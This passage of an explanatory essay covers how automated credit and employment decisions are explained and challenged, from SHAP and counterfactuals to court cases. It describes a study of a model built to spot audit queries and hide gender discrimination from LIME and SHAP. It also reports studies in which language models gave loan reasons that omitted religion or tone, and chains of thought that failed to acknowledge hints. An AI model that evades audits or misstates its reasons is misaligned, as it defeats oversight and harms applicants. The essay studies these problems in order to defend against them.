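Income is the main reason in one column and tenure in the other, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both answers are correct because the columns use different baselines. She scores worse than the average applicant mostly because of her income, and worse than others in her occupation mostly because of her short tenure. A lender's list of her "main reasons" is incomplete without the baseline.

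With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations to score. *SHAP*, the most widely used software for Shapley values, therefore usually samples them, filling in the missing inputs with values from other applicants. *LIME*, another popular tool, makes many altered copies of the application, scores them with the model and fits a simple linear formula to the results. According to Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, it looks for the formula g that minimises

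Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x′ is an altered copy, π gives more weight to copies close to the original, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. For this applicant, LIME would give slopes of about −5 points per £1,000 and −7.5 points per year, whatever the average applicant earns.

Shapley values don't show what would happen if she changed one thing. With five years in the job, she would have scored exactly 50, and the lender would have approved the loan. But subtracting tenure's 20 points from 80 leaves 60, which suggests that longer tenure alone would not have been enough for approval.

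### Finding what would have changed the decision

A *counterfactual explanation* answers that question directly: "With an income of £36,000, you would have been accepted." Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such statements so that they can understand a decision, contest it or change the next one. To find one, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for the altered application x′ that minimises

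λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new score is from the target y′, and d measures how far the new application is from the original, x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. For distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of people's values for input k from the median. If it is £8,000 for income and two years for tenure, an extra £6,000 is a distance of 0.75 and four more years in the job is a distance of 2. The program would therefore suggest the income change. This measure also tends to change only a few inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

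A poor choice of distance can produce absurd advice. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race. With an unadjusted distance, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of 8.4, about twice the usual maximum. The adjusted distance led to changes in the exam score instead.

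For the two Black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

### Advice that an applicant can use

*Actionable recourse* is a person's ability to obtain a different decision by changing things they control. In 2019 Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu described a method for linear models that searches only for feasible changes. It can rule out a change of age, for example, or allow years in a job only to rise.

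Even advice that looks feasible may fail because one change causes another. If the woman finds a new job that pays £36,000, her tenure falls to zero. Her score is then 80 − 30 + 7.5 − 3 = 54.5, and the lender refuses her again. Wachter and colleagues' method treats inputs as independent. They argue that an accurate causal model is hard to build and to explain to the public, and that independence is a reasonable assumption when someone is checking a file for errors. The assumption is less reasonable when someone is using the explanation to decide whether to change jobs.

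The model may also change before she reapplies. Suppose she stays in her job, gets a rise to £36,000 and applies again after a year. Under the old formula, she would score 45.5 and be approved. But if the lender has retrained the model after a year of heavy defaults and every score is now 10 points higher, she will score 55.5 and be refused, even though she did what the lender told her.

One response is to give advice with a safety margin. In 2021, Sohini Upadhyay, Shalmali Joshi and Himabindu Lakkaraju proposed a method for finding changes that would still succeed if the model's weights shifted by a limited amount. Advice to reach £38,000 would still have worked after the retraining, but the applicant would have needed £2,000 more than the original model required. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. That seems fairer, since the lender decides when to retrain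 and the applicant can't predict the result.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation can be clear and still misstate what determined the output. An investigator can test its faithfulness in several ways:

1. Change the factor it names and see whether the output moves. Then change a factor it omits, which should have little effect.
2. Generate the explanation again with new random samples, and again after retraining the model.
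3. Compare explanations from different methods.
4. Try the method on a model whose true reasons are already known.

Changing the factor named in the explanation is usually the best first check, because it tests the model itself. The altered case should be realistic, since a model may behave strangely on impossible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with 15 years in a job.

Running LIME or SHAP several times on the same decision shows whether the explanation depends on their random sampling, and drawing more samples often fixes this. Explanations that change when the model is retrained are harder to fix. If income and savings rise and fall together, one model may rely mainly on income and another, equally accurate, mainly on savings. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good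 models and also place one input above the other in every pair. Reporting income and savings as tied is less satisfying but more honest, and it lets a lender give stable reasons.

### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-one had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One interviewee described a loan refusal where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason to refuse the loan and another treated it as a reason to approve it.

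The researchers then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of model and data. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for some people. Disagreement was generally stronger on a German credit dataset, which has 20 inputs, compared with seven in the COMPAS data. It was severe for a model that classified news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same positions.

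When Krishna and colleagues showed users conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of the responses about how to resolve the conflict either gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or were some form of "I don't know". A better approach is to check what each method measures. In the loan example, LIME's slopes and the two sets of Shapley values differ because they measure different things. If two methods are supposed to measure the same thing and still disagree, the investigator can change the disputed input and see how the output changes.

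*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This may make a model easier to work with, but agreement doesn't prove an explanation is correct, because methods with a shared weakness can agree on a wrong answer.

### What an attribution cannot establish

SHAP values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average baseline score, a property called *completeness*. This makes them less useful for predicting how a change in an input would affect the score. Suppose a model uses only income, gives an applicant 80 and averages 20 over the baseline. Income's SHAP value must be 60, whether a small pay rise would raise her score, lower it or leave it unchanged.

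Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, generalised this point. They considered methods that are complete and also *linear*, which means that when a model simply adds up separate effects, each input's contribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP is one such method. Suppose someone uses its values to decide whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. For models as flexible as neural networks, they proved that

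specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of correct answers in the two situations, each measured on the model that makes it lowest. Guessing achieves the same bound. The proof works because a flexible model can behave in any way near the applicant and still produce any attribution if its behaviour far from the applicant is adjusted.

The researchers also tested ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, because a worst-case theorem might matter little for the models people train. SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method was reliable everywhere.

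The result means that a lender shouldn't turn Shapley values into advice without checking, though it doesn't make them wrong as a division of the score. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. In one example, testing whether a model responds to small changes in ten inputs took about 20,000 queries to reach over 90 per cent sensitivity with no false alarms. Checking one applicant's income takes far fewer, since the lender can score her file with her income set to £31,000, £32,000 and so on.

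### Models built to mislead

Slack and colleagues used models with known reasons to show that a dishonest developer can fool both LIME and SHAP. These tools query a model with altered copies of a case, and many of the copies look unlike any real person. The researchers built a model in two parts:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

On the German credit data, the biased rule, f, decided purely by gender, while the harmless rule, ψ, used only the loan's repayments as a share of income. A separate classifier learned to tell real applications from the altered ones that explanation tools generate, so that the system could send only the real ones to f. Real applicants therefore faced discrimination, but the tools mostly tested the harmless rule. LIME gave the repayment share as the top reason for 91 per cent of applicants, and SHAP for 85 per cent.

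The attack on SHAP was less complete than these figures suggest, because the disguised model matched the original discriminatory decisions for only 80 per cent of applicants, compared with all of them in the attack on LIME. Both attacks depend on recognising artificial cases, so a paired test based on a real application is a good defence. Both versions of the application will usually look realistic, so the model will apply its real rule to each.

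### A language model's stated reasons

A language model can write fluent reasons for refusing a loan that are hard to check by reading. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave seven models 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model suggested factors that might matter and wrote two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The researchers looked for factors that significantly shifted approvals but were cited by the model in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where its decision changed.

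Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the applications differed only by a sentence about religion, but one was approved and the other refused. The explanations described the same debt-to-income ratio as acceptable in one and too high in the other. The difference in that pair could be due to chance, so the evidence of bias is the imbalance across all 2,500 pairs. Two Gemma models also favoured formally written applications, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, and usually did not cite tone.

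Arcuschin and colleagues checked their method by instructing a model to favour or penalise certain factors, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The method found 85 per cent of the secret biases and never flagged an open one as secret. It can still miss any factor that nobody thinks to test.

In most measurements, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and checks whether a model that switches to that answer acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to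 89.9 per cent. The overall rate was 79.4 per cent when the hint was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5 per cent when it was a claim that the model had chosen the hinted answer before.

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's version, which used more explicit hints. A different way of judging the same 10,276 responses raised the overall figure to 82.6 per cent and moved one model from seventh place to first. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, leaving the model with nothing to acknowledge. The studies show that omissions are common, but an investigator can't apply their rates to a loan decision.

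An applicant may see even less, because many services hide the chain of thought and show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that a hint had changed. In 55.4 per cent of them, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the visible answer, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither.

Investigators can also alter the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats a chain of thought as faithful if the prompt affects the answer only through the reasoning. If the reasoning gives low income as the problem, an investigator can edit it to describe a high income and let the model finish. If the model still refuses, it may have taken its answer directly from the application.

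### Incomplete explanations can still be useful

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests with planted hints overlook what explanations get right. They asked whether a model's explanation of one case helps an observer predict its answer to a similar one. Their score is

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

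If an observer predicts 70 per cent of a model's answers correctly without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the score is the 9-point gain divided by the 30 points available, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as health, business and ethics, scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations helped 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that an outsider could not guess.

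However, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five AI observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the women were in the car's path instead, it swerved into the men.

Both sets of findings can be true. An explanation that leaves out religion may mislead people about the few applications where religion decides the outcome and still help them predict most of the others. Mayne and colleagues measured an average over harmless questions, so their results support using a model's stated reasons to understand its usual criteria, but give much weaker support for accepting those reasons in one disputed case.

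### Whether explanations help people find mistakes

The observers in that study were AI models, and people may use explanations differently. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's inputs and weights, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw a formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output. But seeing a supposedly interpretable model could make people worse at noticing and correcting its mistakes, as Krishna and colleagues note. The experimenters suspected that people were overloaded with information, because pointing out a flat's unusual features reduced the difference.

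Explanations can also make people too trusting. In experiments that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested whether people with legal training would trust a bail model that used race. The participants were much more willing to trust it when the explanation replaced race with correlated factors.

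These studies show that a lender can't assume SHAP charts will help its loan officers catch errors. They don't show that explanations are useless, since the results depend on the task and on how the information is shown. The lender could test this by planting known mistakes in old files and comparing how many are caught by officers who have the charts and officers who don't.

Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI* describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations in which most explanation tools served the organisations' own engineers, who used them mainly to check and debug models. An engineer who gets a misleading chart can run further tests, but an applicant usually can't.

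### The case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black-box models and use interpretable ones instead. She reasons that a post hoc explanation can't match the original model in every case, because then it could replace the model. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and an applicant can't know whether hers is one of them.

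Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate on data with meaningful columns, such as income and debt. For a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, her team built an interpretable model of loan risk that was about as accurate as the black boxes they compared it with. Predictive multiplicity supports her argument because, if many different models perform almost equally well, at least one of them may be simple.

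The main argument for complex models is accuracy. Krishna and colleagues write that complex models often outperform simpler ones, and a small gain can matter to the people affected. If a complex model refused 18 per cent of good payers instead of 20 per cent, 20 more in every 1,000 would get a loan. A published formula may also be easier for applicants to game and for competitors to copy.

Mittelstadt observes that a person can grasp a whole model only if it is relatively simple, so people may be able to inspect a formula with 200 terms without understanding it. An interpretable model can also be unfair. Brookings describes a simple algorithm that assigned exam grades to students in England and favoured rich schools by giving weight to each school's past results. But students and journalists could identify that rule and protest against it, which would have been harder with a neural network.

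For a loan decision based on a few dozen numbers, the better policy is to require the lender to justify using a black-box model. The lender can train a black-box model and one that applicants can understand on the same data, then show how many wrong decisions the black-box model avoids. If the difference is negligible, the lender should use the model that applicants can understand.

That comparison is harder when applications include letters or other free text, because simple models handle language poorly. A lender could use a language model only to extract facts from the documents, then make the decision with a readable formula. The model might still extract some facts incorrectly, but the applicant could check a line giving her income and years in the job much more easily than a page of reasoning.

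## Challenging a decision and getting a remedy

An explanation is of little use to a refused applicant unless she can use it to change the result. Doing so can take five steps, and other people hold most of the evidence she needs:

| Step | Evidence that helps | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Learn that a system was used | Notices, contracts with software suppliers, the speed of the reply | The organisation that made the decision |
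| Obtain reasons and records | Input values, score, cut-off, model version, logs | The organisation and its supplier |
| Reproduce or test the result | The formula or weights, or a way to submit altered cases | The supplier |
| Show an error, a defect or discrimination | Payslips and receipts; design and test records; other people's results | The claimant; the manufacturer; the organisation |
| Obtain a correction, a new decision or compensation | Proof of what the right result would have been, and of the loss | The claimant, with help from a rerun |

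Not every claimant needs all five. If a lender typed in the wrong income, a phone call and a payslip may be enough.

### Finding out that a system was involved

Job applicants often have to guess whether software rejected them. Derek Mobley, who is suing the recruitment software company Workday, received one rejection at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests automation, but it doesn't show what kind. A model may have ranked him low, or a simple rule may have excluded everyone who gave a certain answer on the form. He would need the employer's settings and Workday's logs to find out which.

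Some laws now require organisations to tell people more:

| Rule | Whom it helps | What they can get | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | People subject to fully automated decisions with significant effects | An explanation, human review and a chance to contest the decision | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | People harmed by decisions based on listed high-risk systems, even if a person made the final choice | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Starting date has passed, but its effect before December 2027 is uncertain |
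| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refused credit applicants | The main specific reasons | In force |
| California's privacy regulations | People facing significant decisions made with little or no human involvement | Advance notice, an explanation, and a way to opt out or appeal to a person | Duties begin on 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions | People refused jobs, loans, housing and similar opportunities | An explanation, correction of wrong data and human review | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

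### Reasons in the European Union

The Austrian phone customer's case shows how long it can take to get an explanation. She complained to the national data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria to explain how it had assessed her. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that it didn't have to tell her more because of a protected secret, according to Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection*. It lost in 2019, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcement declined to enforce the ruling, so she had to go back to court. A Vienna court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in February 2022. The CJEU ruled three years later, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

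A phone company refused a woman a contract, but the firm that had scored her owed her the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union had held in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if another company relies on it heavily. Under the court's 2025 ruling, the firm must explain the procedure and principles it applied to her data but need not hand over the algorithm, according to the Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025*. The court says the explanation must let her understand and challenge the decision.

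A counterfactual explanation could meet part of that standard, but it would not let her check whether the firm calculated the original score correctly.

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply if a member of staff makes the final choice. Article 86 of the AI Act fills this gap by covering decisions that rely on a high-risk system's output even when a person is involved, and it places the duty to explain on the organisation using the system. The Digital Omnibus postponed the chapter that classifies and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter and kept its starting date of 2 August 2026. A claimant can therefore argue that she already has the right, though a company can reply that no system is legally "high-risk" until the classification rules apply. Until a court settles the point, a claimant in a credit case has a stronger position under the GDPR.

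### Reasons in the United States

A US lender that refuses credit must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the specific main reasons or tell her how to get them. "You did not meet our standards" is not specific enough. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the agency that supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

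The official commentary on these rules allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for applicants who only just passed. As with Shapley values, a different baseline can put a different reason first, so two lenders using the same model could send the same person different letters and both comply with the rules.

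The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau narrowed the federal rules on credit discrimination by removing *disparate impact* from its regulation, effective July 2026. That doctrine let a claimant challenge a neutral rule that disadvantaged a protected group without good reason, even if the lender had not intended it. Lenders still may not discriminate deliberately, including through a proxy, and they must still give reasons. A claimant can still ask a court to find that the statute itself covers disparate impact, but the regulation no longer supports that reading.

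Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024, delayed it, and then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement drops many of the duties to assess and manage risk in advance and focuses on notices, explanations, corrections and human review. California's regulations let a business refuse an opt-out request if it offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The regulations exclude much of the data in loan files, which federal financial privacy law already covers. In both states, people can complain to officials about violations but can't sue under these rules.

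### Scores that Houston's teachers could not check

Even detailed information may not be enough to check a result, as public school teachers in Houston found. The main account of their case is the 2017 opinion of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District*.

From 2011 the school district rated many teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. EVAAS compared the growth in the test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

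SAS kept its program secret even from the district, which did not check the scores. Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the students linked to them. The district conceded that nobody could recompute a score from that information. The teachers' expert could not replicate the scores either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher did.

Correcting a mistake was also difficult because the scores depended on one another. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would require paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which could change all the other teachers' results. To verify her own score, a teacher would therefore have needed data about other teachers' students too.

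The US Constitution requires a public employer to give teachers with protected contracts a fair chance to contest a dismissal. In applying this rule, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests. An appeals court overturned their dismissals because their urine samples had been destroyed and could not be tested independently. Knowing how the laboratory generally worked did not make up for the missing samples. A company that dismisses someone on the basis of a model's output and then deletes the model creates a similar problem.

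The district made two main objections. The first was that teachers didn't need to reproduce scores to the last decimal place. However, a score of −2.01 put a teacher in a different category from −1.99. The second was that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument in 2016 about using COMPAS in sentencing. Smith found the argument implausible in Houston, where official policy pushed managers to remove teachers with low scores.

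Smith let this claim continue towards trial but rejected the teachers' other claims, including the argument that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching. The constitutional test for a rational connection is lenient, and governments may use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' experts had also agreed there was fairly good evidence that scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

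The parties settled in October 2017. The district agreed not to fire teachers over value-added scores as long as teachers could not independently test or challenge those scores, according to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the national teachers' union. The district also paid $237,000 towards the local union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

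The teachers obtained this remedy without proving that any score was wrong. Their strongest argument was that nobody could check whether the scores were right. The constitutional right behind that argument binds only public bodies, so an employee of a private company would need another law to make it.

### When courts presumed that the computer was right

The difficulty of checking a score counted against the employer in Houston, but the law in England and Wales put the burden of challenging computer records on the people accused on the basis of them, with disastrous results for those who ran local post offices.

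Until the end of the 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they used its records. Critics thought sound prosecutions could fail on a technicality. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, called the rule "somewhat onerous" and supported a change, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office’s prosecution rampage*. Parliament repealed the section, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence to the contrary.

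The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu built, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Law Gazette reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of such evidence. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees had known that the system could show false gains and losses.

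A defendant could rebut the presumption by producing evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu held the error records and detailed transaction logs, and few subpostmasters could afford an expert or knew what to request. The presumption was therefore hardest to rebut when the Post Office disclosed little. In 2019, a group of 555 claimants obtained enough technical evidence to prove in the High Court that Horizon's errors could cause shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions by statute in 2024.

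Reform of the presumption has been slow:

- In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change it, in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).
- In February 2026 members of the House of Lords proposed making prosecutors give a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the official record of Parliament. A government minister, Lord Stockwood, spoke of work to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports.
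- In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption and letting courts admit challenged computer evidence only if they were reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after a minister indicated that she would rather use the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, met ten days later. Neither its *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) nor its *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) record any discussion of computer evidence. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which remains a matter for the common law. This makes it doubtful that new rules alone could abolish the presumption, though they could require earlier disclosure of error logs. The presumption remained in place after both meetings, almost seven years after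 the High Court judgment.

Replacing the presumption that computers work correctly is difficult. If prosecutors had to prove that every phone, till and speed camera worked, defendants could delay simple cases by demanding certificates. Peter Fraser, the judge in the 2019 case, has called for flexibility because computer systems will keep getting more complex. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) propose putting the burden on the prosecution and requiring more evidence of reliability for complex systems than for simple ones. This seems better than a single rule, since an AI model's assessment of a suspect needs much more support than the time on a till receipt.

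Experience abroad also weakens the claim that stricter rules are unworkable. France expects digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory authentication process. According to Hansard, Lord Arbuthnot read out this comparison from the minister's own letter and observed that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt.

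The presumption also matters outside criminal trials. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze) points out that it is relevant to payment disputes, where a bank's records may be the main evidence against a customer who denies making a transaction.

### Proving that a product was defective

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes almost the opposite approach for people injured by a product. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but the court can help in two ways.

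First, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. Second, the court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered.
- The product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm.
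- The harm resulted from an obvious malfunction during ordinary use.

The court can also presume that there was a defect, or that it caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Manufacturers can rebut all of these presumptions.

Suppose an automated car bought in 2027 drives into a stationary van in daylight. An injured passenger could use the crash report and photographs to make the claim plausible, then ask for the sensor data, the object list and the planned path. If the manufacturer didn't produce them, the court would presume a defect. That presumption would give a manufacturer a strong reason to search its servers thoroughly in a dispute like the one over Tesla's crash data.

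The directive helps much less with unfair decisions. It lets people claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not for discrimination or purely financial loss. The phone customer could not use it to challenge her score. PocketOS couldn't either, because it is a company and lost data it used for business. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make other legal claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

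For unfair decisions, the GDPR lets people claim compensation for a breach, including for distress. Claimants have to prove actual harm, so a company's failure to explain a score does not automatically entitle them to money.

### Individual claims and group claims

Mobley's lawsuit tests whether the supplier of a hiring tool can be liable for discrimination, as well as the employers who use it. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says employers make the decisions. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly delegated part of their screening to its software.

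In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a *collective action*, which other people can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday told the court that employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. It argued that employers configured the tools too differently for one case to cover everyone. The judge replied that the applicants shared the central question of whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantaged older people.

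That ruling did not decide whether the system discriminates. To show that it does, the applicants need recommendation rates by age, information about qualifications, and the settings each employer used. Workday and its customers hold most of this. Records from thousands of people might establish a pattern that one applicant's hundred rejections can't.

Group claims also let people share the cost of investigating a decision. The Houston teachers had the support of a union with more than 6,100 members, and their case still took three years. A person refused a €10 phone contract would rarely pay for an expert, even with a good case. US law caps punitive damages for an individual credit discrimination claim at $10,000, and an expert's fees could easily exceed that.

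But a group can win and still receive little. The Post Office paid the 555 claimants £57.75 million to settle in 2019, but lawyers and funders took most of it. About £12 million remained, or roughly £22,000 for each claimant, some of whom had lost their homes or gone to prison. The group's main achievement was the technical evidence, which later claimants could use without paying for it again. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* reports that it had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people across all the schemes by the time it responded to the first volume of the inquiry's report.

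Even these schemes were hard to use without legal advice. One of the 19 recommendations in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Chair calls for swift action to deliver full and fair compensation* (2025) was that the government should pay for such advice for Horizon Shortfall Scheme claimants.

### Trade secrets and expert access

A company's reasons for hiding a scoring formula from competitors and customers don't justify keeping it from everyone. The courts in Europe and Texas found different solutions.

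In Europe, a company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The same applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores that the Viennese expert wanted. National law can't require that secrecy always come first. In Houston, Smith let SAS keep its secrets and said the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy of using them to dismiss people.

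A court can also give an expert protected access to the system:

1. The court appoints an expert, or approves one whom a party has chosen, and forbids disclosure of anything beyond the findings.
2. The company preserves the exact model version, the inputs and the settings.
3. The expert recomputes the disputed result in a secure room or on the company's own servers.
4. The expert changes the disputed facts one at a time and runs paired tests.
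5. The claimant receives the results and enough of the method to question them.

Supervised access to the stored model is enough to test whether changing an income or name alters the decision, so the expert may not need to read the weights for steps 3 and 4. If the result depends on other people's data, the expert will need that data too, as in Houston, where source code alone was not enough.

A claimant can't answer evidence that is kept secret from her. An expert who works only for the court may also miss an error that she would recognise immediately, such as an old address or a debt that belongs to someone else. She should at least see all the facts about herself that went into the calculation, since these are rarely the company's trade secrets.

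Access is harder to arrange when the organisation rents its model. The provider may be in another country and unwilling to cooperate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun expect findings based only on a model's outward behaviour to be the hardest to get admitted in court. A lender could avoid some of this trouble with a contract that requires the provider to preserve the model version and cooperate in disputes.

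### How far reproducibility supports a remedy

The Houston case makes it tempting to treat reproducibility as the key to a remedy. Its value depends on what went wrong:

| Complaint | What a faithful rerun shows | What else the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation or copying error | A score that differs from the recorded one | Little else |
| Wrong facts about the person | The same score, until someone corrects the facts | Documents with the right facts |
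| A result that depends on chance | How often the decision changes | A legal right or company policy that allows a new decision |
| Faulty software | Possibly the same fault again | An independent record to compare |
| Discrimination | The same biased result | Other people's results or a paired test |
| An unreasonable rule | That the organisation followed its rule | Evidence of how badly the rule works, and a law against using it |

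The loan applicant has a risk score of 80, and the lender refuses anyone above 50. Suppose her income is £36,000 but a clerk entered £30,000. Rerunning the formula on the lender's file gives 80 again, which makes the refusal look correct. Rerunning it with the income on her payslip gives 50, so she qualifies. The second run exposes the error and shows that she lost the loan because of it, which she would have to prove to claim compensation.

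A decision that depended on chance is harder to challenge legally. The applicant whose loan file the language model refused in 37 of 100 runs has a good argument for a new decision, but no general rule requires a private lender to be consistent. Applicants whom a different, equally accurate model would have approved face the same difficulty.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the original result was correct. If investigators had put the same transactions through the faulty Horizon software again, it could have produced the same false shortfall. They needed evidence from outside the system, such as receipts, bank records or a count of the cash. An exact rerun can also make an unfair rule seem fairer than it is. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness would have given a Black patient the same misleading score every time.

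The Houston teachers might have faced this problem if SAS had published everything. They could have checked their scores, and some would probably have found mistakes. But a teacher whose low score was correctly calculated would have lost her best legal argument, because Smith had already rejected the challenge to the method itself.

Reproducibility therefore strongly supports a claim that an organisation misapplied its own rule, but only weakly supports a claim that the rule is bad. The contrast between Houston and Horizon shows that it also matters who bears the consequences when a rerun is impossible.

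### The case for fresh human review

Some people would rather have a new decision than an explanation of the old one. The phone customer wanted a contract, and someone who looked at her income and payment history could have decided in an afternoon whether to offer her one. A fresh review doesn't require the old model, its seed or its trade secrets. It also works when nobody can explain a neural network's output in terms the applicant can use. These are strong reasons to make review the first remedy for everyday decisions about credit, housing or jobs.

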